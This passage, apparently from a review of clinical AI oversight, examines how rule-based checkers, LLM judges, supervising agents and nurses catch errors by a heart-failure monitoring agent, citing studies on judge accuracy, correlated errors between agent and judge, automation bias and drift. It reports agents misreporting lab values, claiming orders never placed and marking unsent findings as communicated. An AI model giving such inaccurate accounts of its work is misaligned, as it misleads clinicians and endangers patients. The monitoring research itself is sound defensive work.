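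Such a trial also takes so long that the model is outdated by the time the results are published. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled their last patient in July 2025, and the journal accepted the paper in June 2026, when GPT-4o was well behind the leading models. A clinic that later replaces the model can't assume the trial's result holds for the new one, but it can at least repeat the replay, the stress tests and a period in shadow mode before nurses receive the new model's alerts.

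## Automated checks on the agent's work

Tests before launch can't cover every patient, so a clinic also has to check the agent's runs after launch. A service that takes 1,000 readings a day produces 1,000 trajectories, far more than its nurses could read, so software has to do much of the checking.

A *rule-based checker* is an ordinary program that checks each run against rules people wrote in advance. An *LLM judge* is a second language model that reads the agent's output or trajectory and looks for errors. A clinic can also run both and send a warning if either finds a problem.

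| Check | What it sees | What it returns | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | Tool calls, replies and structured parts of the answer | Pass or fail for each rule | Errors that no rule covers, including most poor judgements |
| LLM judge | Whatever the designer supplies, from the final answer to the full log | A verdict, often with the suspected step and type of error | Errors that leave its input unchanged, and many omissions |
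| Both | The inputs of each | A warning if either one objects | Errors outside the rules that the judge also accepts |

### Rules for each step

For Mrs. Alder's agent, one rule might require a search for discharge summaries after any recent hospital stay, which would catch a skipped summary. Another might convert every weight in the message to kilograms and compare it with the record, which would catch the false discharge weight of 70.0 kg. Neither rule would flag the message if the agent blamed a three-kilogram gain on a dressing gown.

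*EchoMERIT* (2026) uses rules in this way for agents that interpret heart ultrasound scans. Its checker validates each tool's inputs and outputs without calling a language model. It also flags cases where two programs' estimates of the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, differ by at least 10 percentage points. A second set of rules checks the draft answer before release. The rule checks take less than a millisecond and give the same result every time. MedGuard also uses fixed rules, but mainly to repair failed requests.

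### Comparing a faulty run with its correct twin

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested rule-based checks and LLM judges on the same errors. Two open-weight agents worked through tasks from MedAgentBench, the simulated record system. Ghafouri kept the runs that passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based checker, and scripted runs where no suitable agent run existed, for a total of 193 correct runs. Inserting one error at a time into these produced 416 faulty runs covering eight types of error. Six open-weight judges from the Qwen, gpt-oss and Gemma families then assessed the correct and faulty runs separately.

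A judge that flags every run catches every error, so its detection rate alone means little. Ghafouri therefore used *paired discrimination*, following Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct twins flagged.

A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that flags 70 of 100 faulty runs scores only 0.10 if it also flags 60 of the 100 matching correct runs.

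If an agent orders potassium without first checking the patient's potassium level, its final answer, "potassium ordered", is the same as in a correct run. A judge that sees only the task and the answer therefore can't tell the two runs apart except by luck. In Ghafouri's test, paired discrimination on such errors was −0.01, while the judges flagged 56% of the correct runs. Mohammadi found the same problem in a simulated customer support desk, where a judge flagged 34% to 76% of runs with faults that left the reply unchanged, but flagged the matching correct runs just as often.

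The results improved when the judges saw more of the run. In this table, all the judges had instructions to examine each step.

| What the judge saw | Paired discrimination, answer unchanged | Paired discrimination, answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the EHR's replies | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
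| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Showing the judge the replies to the agent's requests raised paired discrimination by 0.39 overall and by 0.64 for misreported values. Without them, a judge can see that the agent requested a potassium result and reported 4.1, but not that the laboratory returned 6.1. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it lowered paired discrimination on misreported values by 0.18, perhaps because a fluent explanation made the wrong number look right. Changing the judge's instructions made a difference of at most 0.10, much less than changing its evidence.

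### What rules and judges each caught

The next table shows the share of faults detected when the judges saw the full trajectory. The "average judge" column is the average of the six judges' detection rates. In the last column, a fault counts as detected if most of the judges flagged it.

| Fault | Faulty runs | Rules | Average judge | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
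| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 78% | 85% |
| Laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 70% | 49% | 35% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong code | 60 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| All faults | 416 | 71% | 84% | 87% |

The benchmark's grader, which has the reference answers, caught 91% of the faults but none of the 38 skipped laboratory checks, because it scores the order, which was still correct in those cases.

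Voting made the judges worse at catching misreported values, because most judges missed most of these errors and outvoted the few that flagged them. Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine in which the judge had identified a contradiction between the reported value and the record but had not flagged it. Clearer instructions about what counts as unsafe might lead judges to flag some of these errors.

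Combining the rules with the majority of judges raised detection to 97%. The rules caught every fault in five of the eight types, and the majority caught every wrong unit and wrong code. The 11 to 14 faults that both missed must therefore all be misreported values, about a fifth of that type. The false discharge weight in Mrs. Alder's message is a misreported value.

The 97% probably overstates how well the rules work. Every correct run had to pass the rule-based checker to enter the study, so the checker could not raise a false alarm. Its rules also closely match several of the faults Ghafouri inserted. Each faulty run contained only one error, the tasks were short, and 32 of the 34 correct runs with medication orders were scripted. The judges were open-weight models with at most about 120 billion parameters, and the strongest commercial models would probably do better.

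Medical training didn't make the model a better judge. MedGemma 27B scored 0.73 on paired discrimination, while Gemma 3 27B, the general model of the same size, scored 0.81. MedGemma was also the only judge that missed any tenfold overdoses, four of nine.

### How many warnings would be correct

Even a good judge raises mostly false warnings if the agent rarely makes errors, for the same reason that a monitoring agent with 90% sensitivity and specificity can have a low positive predictive value. Ghafouri calculates that 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct if 1% of runs were faulty, and 63% if 5% were.

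Gemma 3 27B, used as a judge, flagged 85% of faulty runs and about 2.6% of correct ones. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 runs are faulty, it flags 85 of them and about 257 of the 9,900 correct runs, so 25% of its 342 warnings are right. If 500 are faulty, it flags 425 of them and about 246 of the 9,500 correct runs, so 63% of its warnings are right. As a clinic improves its agent, a larger share of the judge's warnings will therefore be false, even if the judge stays the same.

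The agents in this study made errors far more often than that. Of their 1,260 unaltered runs, 25% failed at least one rule. The rules also flagged nine (1.5%) of the 587 runs that the benchmark's grader accepted. In all nine, the agent was right to place no order but had never fetched the laboratory result that would justify the decision. A monitoring agent makes the same error when it answers "not an issue" without checking the data.

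Judges may do worse on live work than on inserted faults. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an agent that takes food and drink orders for brands in South-East Asia. Its built-in judge caught well under a quarter of the systematic problems that people found in the transcripts. The judge's instructions covered the customer's intent, the brand's tone and personalization, which may explain why it missed other problems.

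### Finding what a report leaves out

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges notice omissions. The researchers built 500 pairs of clinical notes from transcripts of medical consultations. One note in each pair was complete according to a checked list of facts from the transcript, and the other contained one error. The error was an omission in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. The main results cover 495 of the pairs.

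The researchers compared eight simple judge designs, which varied in whether the judge had to check completeness as well as accuracy, whether it gave a verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answered once or eight times. They measured the share of pairs in which the judge rated the flawed note below its twin, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.5. The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

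Fox and colleagues also call their measure paired discrimination, but on Ghafouri's scale guessing gives 0. For a judge that answers only yes or no, the two are related by

Fox's measure = (1 + Ghafouri's measure) / 2.

Ghafouri's overall result of 0.75 with the full trajectory would therefore be about 0.88 on Fox's scale. The studies still aren't directly comparable, because their tasks were different.

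In practice, a judge has no correct version of the note for comparison. Without one, the design that did best on pairs flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could easily be chance. An omitted fact leaves nothing to examine, either for the judge or for a nurse who reads the message about Mrs. Alder. Rewording the instructions, taking more votes and using a program to search for better instructions did not produce a usable detector.

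What helped was to turn the search for omissions into a series of specific questions:

1. A language model lists the medically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. It found about 39 per consultation.
2. A second step removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades how serious it would be to lose each one.
3. The judge decides whether each fact is in the note.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

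This method flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete notes. It caught 39.7% of the omissions graded critical. A cheaper version uses one call to a model that is allowed to reason for longer, and that call both lists and checks the facts. It flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete notes, at about $0.05 per note instead of $0.45. However, it returns only a score, while the longer method identifies the missing fact, so a nurse knows what to look for.

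In the fourth step, the software flags a note if any critical fact is absent. If it averaged the answers instead, one missing fact among about 38 would barely change the result. On a subset of the same notes, this rule caught 20.6% of those with omissions, compared with 7.6% for averaging at the same false alarm rate.

Both methods still miss most omissions. They did worst when the note left out the main statement of a fact but mentioned the fact elsewhere, usually under another heading. Of 57 such notes, the longer method caught none and the other caught four. The longer method was also poor at detecting added or altered facts, scoring 0.66, so a clinic would need to use an ordinary judge alongside it.

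The thresholds didn't carry over to 261 notes from commercial scribes either. False alarm rates rose to 22.4% for the longer method and 44.2% for the cheaper one, although some of those alarms may have been justified, because the earlier review that cleared the notes was less strict. After Fox and colleagues reset the cheaper method's threshold on these notes, it flagged 32.2% of the notes with omissions and 5.2% of the others.

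For Mrs. Alder, the list would ideally include the halved furosemide dose, and the judge would then find it missing from the message to the nurse. But her record covers years rather than one conversation and would yield far more than 39 facts. A clinic might limit the list to changes since her last check. Even then, the list can include the new dose only if the software compiling it has read the discharge summary.

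### Checking an action before it takes effect

A check must run before an agent acts to stop an error, because a check after the run can only report it. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six agents, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol. The agents prepared records about synthetic patients, such as a summary of who had been told about a finding. In 43 of the 91 test cases, one document contained a plausible but misleading statement, such as the wrong side of the body in a transfer letter.

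Each agent worked through every case under three levels of protection, for a total of 1,638 runs. With only permissions and basic system checks, 19.4% of runs contained a high-severity error. The rate was 16.7% with 11 added rules, such as a requirement that cited sources exist and be current. It fell to 13.2% when an LLM judge with access to every document the agent could read also reviewed each action that passed the rules. The difference with the rules alone may be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 6.1 points lower to 0.5 higher), but the 6.2-point reduction with both the rules and the judge is clearer (3.0 to 9.5).

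In one run, a scan had shown a blood clot in the lungs, but nobody had yet told the patient's doctors. An X-ray report from the day before recorded that someone had passed on a different finding. The agent copied that finding into the scan summary, marked as communicated, so a reader might have thought the doctors already knew the scan's results. A rule blocked the entry because its source belonged to another examination. The agent removed the entry and asked for someone to tell the doctors about the clot in person.

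Together, the rules and the judge prevented only about a third of the high-severity errors, compared with 97% in Ghafouri's study. Different types of errors probably explain much of the gap. Ghafouri inserted clear-cut errors into correct runs, while these agents made their own mistakes, often by relying on a misleading document. They opened that document in 83% of runs whether or not they went on to make an error, so they usually went wrong by giving evidence the wrong weight rather than by missing it. The judge read the same document and may have relied on it too.

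Between 64% and 68% of the actions that the checks blocked would not have caused an error. The agent could revise each blocked action twice, and Eminovic and colleagues detected no drop in the share of tasks completed correctly. In monitoring, blocking an action could delay an alert. A clinic might therefore send emergency alerts at once and check them afterwards.

A check that runs only before an action can also miss some monitoring decisions, because an agent that decides "not an issue" may take no action. The agents in the radiology study had to submit a completion report, which the checks also covered. A clinic could similarly require the agent to file each "not an issue" verdict with its evidence, and run the checks before accepting the verdict.

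### When the agent and the judge make the same mistake

If the agent wrongly decides that a patient is fine and the judge agrees, nobody gets a warning. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the shared rate is

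*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose the agent and the judge each wrongly accept 10% of cases that need action. If their errors were independent, both would wrongly accept 1% of these cases. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, both would wrongly accept 4.2%.

Choosing a judge from a different model family is a common remedy for shared errors, but it helped very little in this study of 15 open-weight models and simple factual claims. Gorbett and colleagues mostly measured errors by reading the models' internal activity, and found an average error correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. In the example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the shared error rate from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving the judge's own error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce it to 2.9%. In the study's measurements, both models accepted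 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. A second method of reading the models' activity found a slight difference in the opposite direction.

Better models may not solve this either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models that shared a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities grew. A stronger judge can still be useful because it makes fewer mistakes overall, but its agreement with a strong agent is weaker evidence than it seems that the agent is right.

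Software can detect some shared errors without access to the right answer. For example, it can prompt both models to say whether Mrs. Alder has gained more than 2 kg and, separately, whether she has gained 2 kg or less. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error, because only one of the statements can be true. But if both models answer both questions wrong, the check misses the error, because their answers are as consistent as correct ones would be.

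Adding more language-model judges helps little when they make many of the same errors. The best of Ghafouri's six judges scored 0.81 on paired discrimination, and all six combined scored about 0.85. Adding rules to the judges' majority vote helped more, raising detection from 87% to 97%, because rules fail for different reasons than language models do.

A judge that reads only the trajectory also can't find evidence in documents the agent never fetched, such as Mrs. Alder's discharge summary. The judge would need its own access to her record, or a rule that requires the agent to search it.

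### The supervising agent in ADVOCATE

ADVOCATE is the ARPA-H programme that is funding autonomous agents for heart failure care and a second AI to supervise them. ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), the original call for proposals from January, requires the supervising agent to:

- assess the risk from action or inaction, the urgency of the patient's condition, and the accuracy and uncertainty of the clinical agent's reasoning;
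- let each output proceed or send it to a clinician for review;
- stop the clinical agent and switch it to a safe mode if its reasoning gets worse;
- keep audit logs, watch for drift and supply data to regulators.

The explicit mention of inaction is important because a check on actions alone would miss an agent's failure to act. The supervisor must also work for any disease, and its developers must seek FDA qualification for it as a tool for evaluating medical devices. ARPA-H wants to move beyond the current practice of having clinicians approve a model's outputs before treatment, so an error that the supervisor misses could reach the patient directly.

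The call's target for judging the clinical agent's accuracy is more than 85% in the first phase and more than 95% in the second. The targets for judging urgency and risk are 90% and 97%. The supervisor must respond within three seconds at first and later within one, which leaves little time to search a long record.

These percentages are hard to interpret without definitions. The clinical agent's target is a serious error rate below 3%. At 3%, a supervisor that approved every output would be right 97% of the time, which would beat the 95% target if that meant overall accuracy. If the target means 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, then among 10,000 outputs with 300 serious errors, the supervisor would catch 285 errors and miss 15. It would also stop 485 outputs without serious errors, so only 37% of its interventions would be correct. The programme's independent evaluator, the Johns Hopkins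 University Applied Physics Laboratory, is to help refine the measures.

The call requires that the two agents be developed and trained separately to limit "AI sycophancy". ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* adds that a team applying to build both had to submit technically independent proposals. But the call also excludes projects that build a foundation model (the large general model underneath an agent) from scratch, so both agents will run on existing models. If they use the same one, they may share many of the same errors despite separate training.

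According to ARPA-H, Stanford's supervisor will first filter for outliers, then apply rules, and finally use an auditing agent that gives reasons for its verdict on each claim. Each stage takes more computing power than the one before, so the early stages presumably decide which cases the auditing agent examines. If so, the auditing agent might never examine a wrong "not an issue" judgment that looks like thousands of correct ones.

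## Clinicians as a check on the agent

When a rule or an LLM judge flags something the agent has done, the case usually goes to a clinician. Clinicians can also check the agent's work directly, either by approving each output before it takes effect (*approval*) or by watching an agent that acts unless someone stops it (*supervision*). Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, call these "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" oversight.

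Suppose the agent recommends doubling Mrs. Alder's furosemide. If the change needs approval, a doctor reads the proposal first and can catch a wrong dose, a wrong patient or a discharge weight that doesn't match the record. If the doctor only supervises, the dose changes in an hour unless she cancels it. She may notice a pattern, such as twenty dose increases in one morning, but she will catch an error in Mrs. Alder's case only if she opens the case in time. When the doctor is too busy to look, requiring approval leaves Mrs. Alder without the increase even if she needs it, while supervision lets the new dose go ahead unchecked.

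Clinicians can remove many visible errors when they check an agent's output before approving it. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be harder to find.

Neither arrangement reveals a miss if the clinician sees only alerts. If the agent has sensitivity *s* and the reviewer wrongly dismisses a share *d* of the correct alerts, the sensitivity after review is

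*s* × (1 − *d*),

which can never be higher than *s*. In the earlier example of 10,000 readings, a perfect reviewer would discard all 990 false alarms and still leave the 10 misses untouched. One who wrongly dismissed 5% of the correct alerts would lower the sensitivity from 90% to 85.5%. To find misses, someone has to look at patients the agent didn't flag, for instance by checking a random sample.

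### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias can lead a clinician to accept a wrong output, or to do nothing because the system gave no alert. Recent experiments with language models mostly concern the first problem.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

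Three other studies relied on mistakes the models made by themselves:

- Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each about skin disease. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer from a system built on Llama-4 Scout, along with the passages it cited, and could change their minds.
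- Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. Chance decided whether they worked alone or with advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.
- Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, chosen at random, an assistant built on GPT-4o displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation.

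| Study | Accuracy without advice | Accuracy with advice | When advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial in Pakistan | Not tested | 84.9% (all advice correct) | 73.3% (three of six recommendations wrong) |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 34% correct, down from 52% before the advice |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Control group | 2.5 to 12.2 points above the control group | 25% to 80% gave the model's wrong diagnosis |
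| Cusacovich and colleagues | 62.3% | 74.6% | 55.8% gave the wrong suggestion, against 38.8% who hadn't seen it |

The accuracy figures aren't comparable across rows. For example, the Pakistani trial scored the quality of the physicians' reasoning, while Cusacovich and colleagues counted a consultation as correct if any of up to three diagnoses was right.

The published counts from Chanda and colleagues can be split by whether the system was right. When it was right (644 decisions), the physicians' share of correct answers rose from 73% to 90% after they saw its advice. When it was wrong (92 decisions), their share fell from 52% to 34%. The physicians gained overall because the system was right seven times as often as it was wrong. If they had reacted the same way to a system that was right less than about 53% of the time, its advice would have lowered their overall accuracy.

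The 73.3% in the Pakistani trial understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in that group were sound. If the physicians did as well as the other group on the three cases with sound recommendations, they averaged about 62% on the three with errors. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger. But the trial had no group without advice, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

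Doctors who agree with a wrong answer aren't always showing automation bias, because some would have made the same mistake alone. Cusacovich and colleagues measured this by running the assistant in the background during unaided consultations. When its main suggestion was wrong, 38.8% of doctors who couldn't see it gave the same diagnosis. Among doctors who could see it, 55.8% did, but the difference may be due to chance (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio 0.89 to 5.19). One of the study's three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

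Spitzer and colleagues made no such correction, so their 25% to 80% includes errors the radiologists would have made unaided. The format of the advice seemed to matter, though. When GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses and the first was wrong, 63% to 80% of radiologists gave that diagnosis, compared with 25% to 31% when it gave a single diagnosis or a step-by-step explanation. The step-by-step format also produced the highest accuracy, 12.2 points above the control group, partly because GPT-4 was right more often in this format. On cases where GPT-4's correctness did not vary by format, the explanations had no significant advantage.

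Harm also depends on how often the system errs. In a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis from lung tissue, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and a pathologist made a worse diagnosis by adopting its error in only 12 of those. A trial with errors planted in half the cases measures how people respond to wrong advice, but not how many patients that advice would affect in practice. Rare errors may be harder to catch, however, because a nurse who has seen 200 correct alerts has less reason to doubt the next one.

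*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also offers some reassuring evidence from real care. It tested a chatbot that assessed patients before they saw a specialist. The physicians' notes showed no detectable difference with and without the chatbot, so the physicians were probably not copying its assessments. However, the same result would appear if they had largely ignored it.

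Nurses answer many monitoring alerts. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although they reported less trust in them. Nurses may therefore follow a bad alert even when they distrust it.

### Failing to act because the system was silent

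In all of these experiments, participants were given a case and asked for an answer. A nurse monitoring 200 patients in their homes may get no such prompt for the patients the agent doesn't flag. If she has to countersign each "not an issue" verdict, a wrong verdict is a form of wrong advice, so the experiments give some indication of how she will respond. If the agent reports only the patients it flags, she may never open the other records, and the experiments don't measure how often that happens.

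The damage depends on how carefully she would otherwise have checked. Let *q* be the share of the agent's misses that she finds on her own. Together they catch

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*

of the emergencies. Suppose that a nurse working alone would catch 60%, and that the agent catches 90%. If she still finds 60% of what the agent misses, they catch 96% between them. If she stops looking at unflagged patients, they catch 90%, so trusting the silence costs six points but the patients are still better off than without the agent. With an agent that catches only 50%, they would be worse off. These numbers are invented, and the first case is optimistic because the agent's misses may be hard for a nurse to spot too.

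A proper test would give nurses a whole list of patients, have the agent fail to flag some who are deteriorating, and compare the nurses with a group that had no agent. Adding false alarms to the same test would show whether they or the missed alerts do more harm.

### The average effect of working with a language model

A 2026 meta-analysis pooled studies of people working with language models. According to *From model failure to system harm*, it found potential benefits that depend on the task, with substantial uncertainty across outcomes. A clinic therefore can't expect an average gain from these studies to hold for monitoring.

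An earlier meta-analysis, Feuerriegel's *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, covered 498 physicians in 15 studies published up to June 2025. It found that LLM assistance improved diagnostic accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, the average physician with an LLM would do better than about 58% of physicians without one. The gain is modest and applies to diagnosis, where the clinician already knows that the patient needs attention.

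Pooled averages also hide the pattern in Chanda and colleagues' data, where good advice improved performance and bad advice worsened it. The cases with bad advice matter most for a reviewer whose job is to catch the agent's errors.

### Nurses' accounts

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report from the AI Now Institute, describes what this work is like on a hospital ward. It follows Susan, a fictional nurse whose shift combines the experiences of real nurses. She checks AI-written chart summaries and orders for errors and suggests corrections. While she is on her way to one patient, a "virtual nurse" sends an alert telling her to go to another who might fall. She never learns who or where the virtual nurse is. By morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI technology.

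Wells and Park drew on focus groups with nurses, a workshop, and industry and news sources. They argue that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without guidance on who is responsible for an error. The report is qualitative and openly critical of the AI industry, so it can't establish how common these experiences are or whether the tools help patients overall. But it describes a problem that accuracy studies leave out, which is that correcting outputs and answering alerts take nurses away from patients whose problems they might have noticed themselves.

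Two other accounts suggest why nurses may struggle to act as an independent check. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how a sepsis flag at a Nevada hospital led the charge nurse to tell a colleague, Adam Hart, to room a patient at once and start treatment. Hart received the alert as an instruction from the nurse in charge, which is harder to question than a flag on a screen. A nurse called Maria told American Nurse that after three false alarms in a month, she had begun to delay her responses while she worked out whether alerts were real. That is a sensible way to avoid accepting wrong advice, but it delays care when the alert is right.

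### How much protection supervision gives

Goodman and Morgan argue that supervision from a distance is weak protection. They compare the supervisor to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student turns up at the office. The agent must recognize unusual cases and its own limits, and call for help. They think current AI is much worse at this than at diagnosis. The models that picked an answer when no option was correct and the agents that closed investigations too early are evidence for this. They add that handing over a case is also risky, because the agent may give the clinician too little information to see the problem, or so much that the clinician misses it.

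One reply is that clinicians also make mistakes. In the Sentinel study, all three clinicians agreed on fewer than half of the readings. The family doctors in the Spanish study missed the diagnosis in more than a third of difficult cases when they worked alone. *Analysis of Influencing Factors of Junior ICU Nurses' Recognition and Response Abilities* cites an estimate that 11% of patient deaths are due to inaction or to insufficient awareness that the patient was getting worse.

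A reviewer can also make a good system worse. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarizes a review of 106 experiments, not all of them medical. People with AI outperformed people alone in 85% of the studies, but on average the combination did slightly worse than the better of the two alone. If the agent is more accurate than its reviewer, some of the reviewer's corrections will be mistakes.

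The reply is a decent argument for using an accurate agent, but the agent's accuracy doesn't make supervision more effective. Patients may be safer with a good agent and a distant supervisor than with an overworked nurse and no agent. Problems the agent missed would still go unnoticed, because the supervisor sees little besides what the agent passes on.

### Comparing the remedies

The most direct evidence is on *showing source data*, and it is mixed. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians who started with a wrong answer switched to the system's correct one in 76.9% of cases if they thought a citation supported it, and in 34.0% if they didn't. When physicians started with the right answer and the system was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought the system's answer lacked support, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought it was supported. The groups are small, and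 the researchers didn't randomize the citations. Still, a passage on the right disease seems to have made some wrong answers more convincing.

A nurse should find data from the patient's own record easier to judge than a textbook passage, but can't check everything. In *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis*, the model cited an average of 13 sources per case, too many for readers to verify. A monitoring agent would do better to show the two or three record entries that determined the urgency, with their dates.

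Warning physicians about the quality of the advice may also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 physicians with AI training were given six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit depends on the rating models spotting the error, and language models make many of the same mistakes.

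The evidence that an *independent first judgement* protects against anchoring is weak. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial with 70 clinicians in which average accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% with conventional resources. The difference between the two orders wasn't significant, and the AI alone scored 90%. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also committed to an answer first, yet gave up a correct one in 17 of the 48 cases where the system disagreed and was wrong.

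If a nurse rates some unflagged patients before she sees the agent's verdicts, her disagreements with the agent can reveal cases it missed. She doesn't have to be more accurate than the agent for this to help, because the benefit comes from having her assess unflagged patients.

The evidence for *protected review time* is only indirect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, and in 38 of 560 assessments (7%) they abandoned a correct first judgement after wrong AI advice. Time pressure didn't change how often this happened, but it appeared to make the errors larger. More review time might therefore reduce the size of these errors but not their number.

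Reviewing also takes some of the time that AI is supposed to save. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot trial in Kyoto, physicians who edited AI drafts finished discharge summaries about a minute sooner than those who wrote their own, a difference that could be due to chance. For a service with 1,000 readings a day, spending 30 seconds reviewing each one would take more than eight hours. A clinic that wants nurses to approve every verdict has to provide enough staff for that work, or the nurses will approve verdicts without reading them.

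*Planted test cases* would let a clinic measure how often its own reviewers catch errors, as the two trials with planted errors did. The clinic would mix simulated patients into the work queue, some with false alerts and some with emergencies marked "not an issue". If reviewers caught 20 of 30 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 81%, so small tests can reveal a serious problem but not a modest change. The trials show that planted errors can expose automation bias, but not that planting them regularly reduces it. The clinic must also keep the simulated cases out of real patients' records and withdraw them before anyone orders treatment.

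The case for giving clinicians authority to stop the agent rests more on reasoning and surveys than on experiments. *From model failure to system harm* cites work arguing that a clinician's presence isn't enough unless the clinician also has knowledge, attention, authority and a real opportunity to intervene. Advisory Board (2024) reported a survey in which 40% of nurses at facilities with automated predictions couldn't change the scores to reflect their own judgement. Such a nurse may recognize that the agent is wrong about Mrs. Alder and still be unable to correct it. She needs to be able to override a single verdict, and someone on every shift needs to be able to switch the agent off. The clinic also needs a fallback, such as fixed weight limits and a nurse to respond when a patient crosses one, because stopping the agent would otherwise leave every patient unmonitored.

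## Measuring errors after deployment

Staff who can switch the agent off still need to know when its performance has got worse. The error rates a clinic measured before launch apply to the patients, data and software of that time. If any of these changes later, the agent's performance can change too, a problem known as drift.

### Why performance changes

Several kinds of change could affect Mrs. Alder's agent:

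- *New patients.* The clinic starts to accept people on dialysis, who normally gain weight between treatments and lose it again at each one. The agent mistakes the gain for worsening heart failure.
- *Altered coding.* The laboratory moves potassium to a new code. A search for the old code now returns nothing, without an error message.
- *A broken data feed.* The link to the other hospital fails, and discharge summaries stop arriving.
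- *New treatment rules.* Doctors begin to lower furosemide routinely when they add another drug that sheds fluid, so a halved dose becomes a weaker warning sign.
- *A prompt edit.* Someone tells the agent to raise fewer alerts about home scales, and it begins to dismiss real weight gains.
- *A model update.* The supplier replaces the language model, and the new version gives the same evidence a different weight.

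A trained risk score tends to get worse over time because new patients differ from the past patients it was fitted to. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals can't assume the same decline in language models, which aren't trained for one task in one group of patients. Their performance depends more on the prompt, the setting and how current their knowledge is. Hospitals also don't always know when a supplier has changed a model. An agent's error rate could therefore rise suddenly, and a clinic that checks once a year might not notice for months. The paper illustrates its argument with invented examples and doesn't measure how often this happens.

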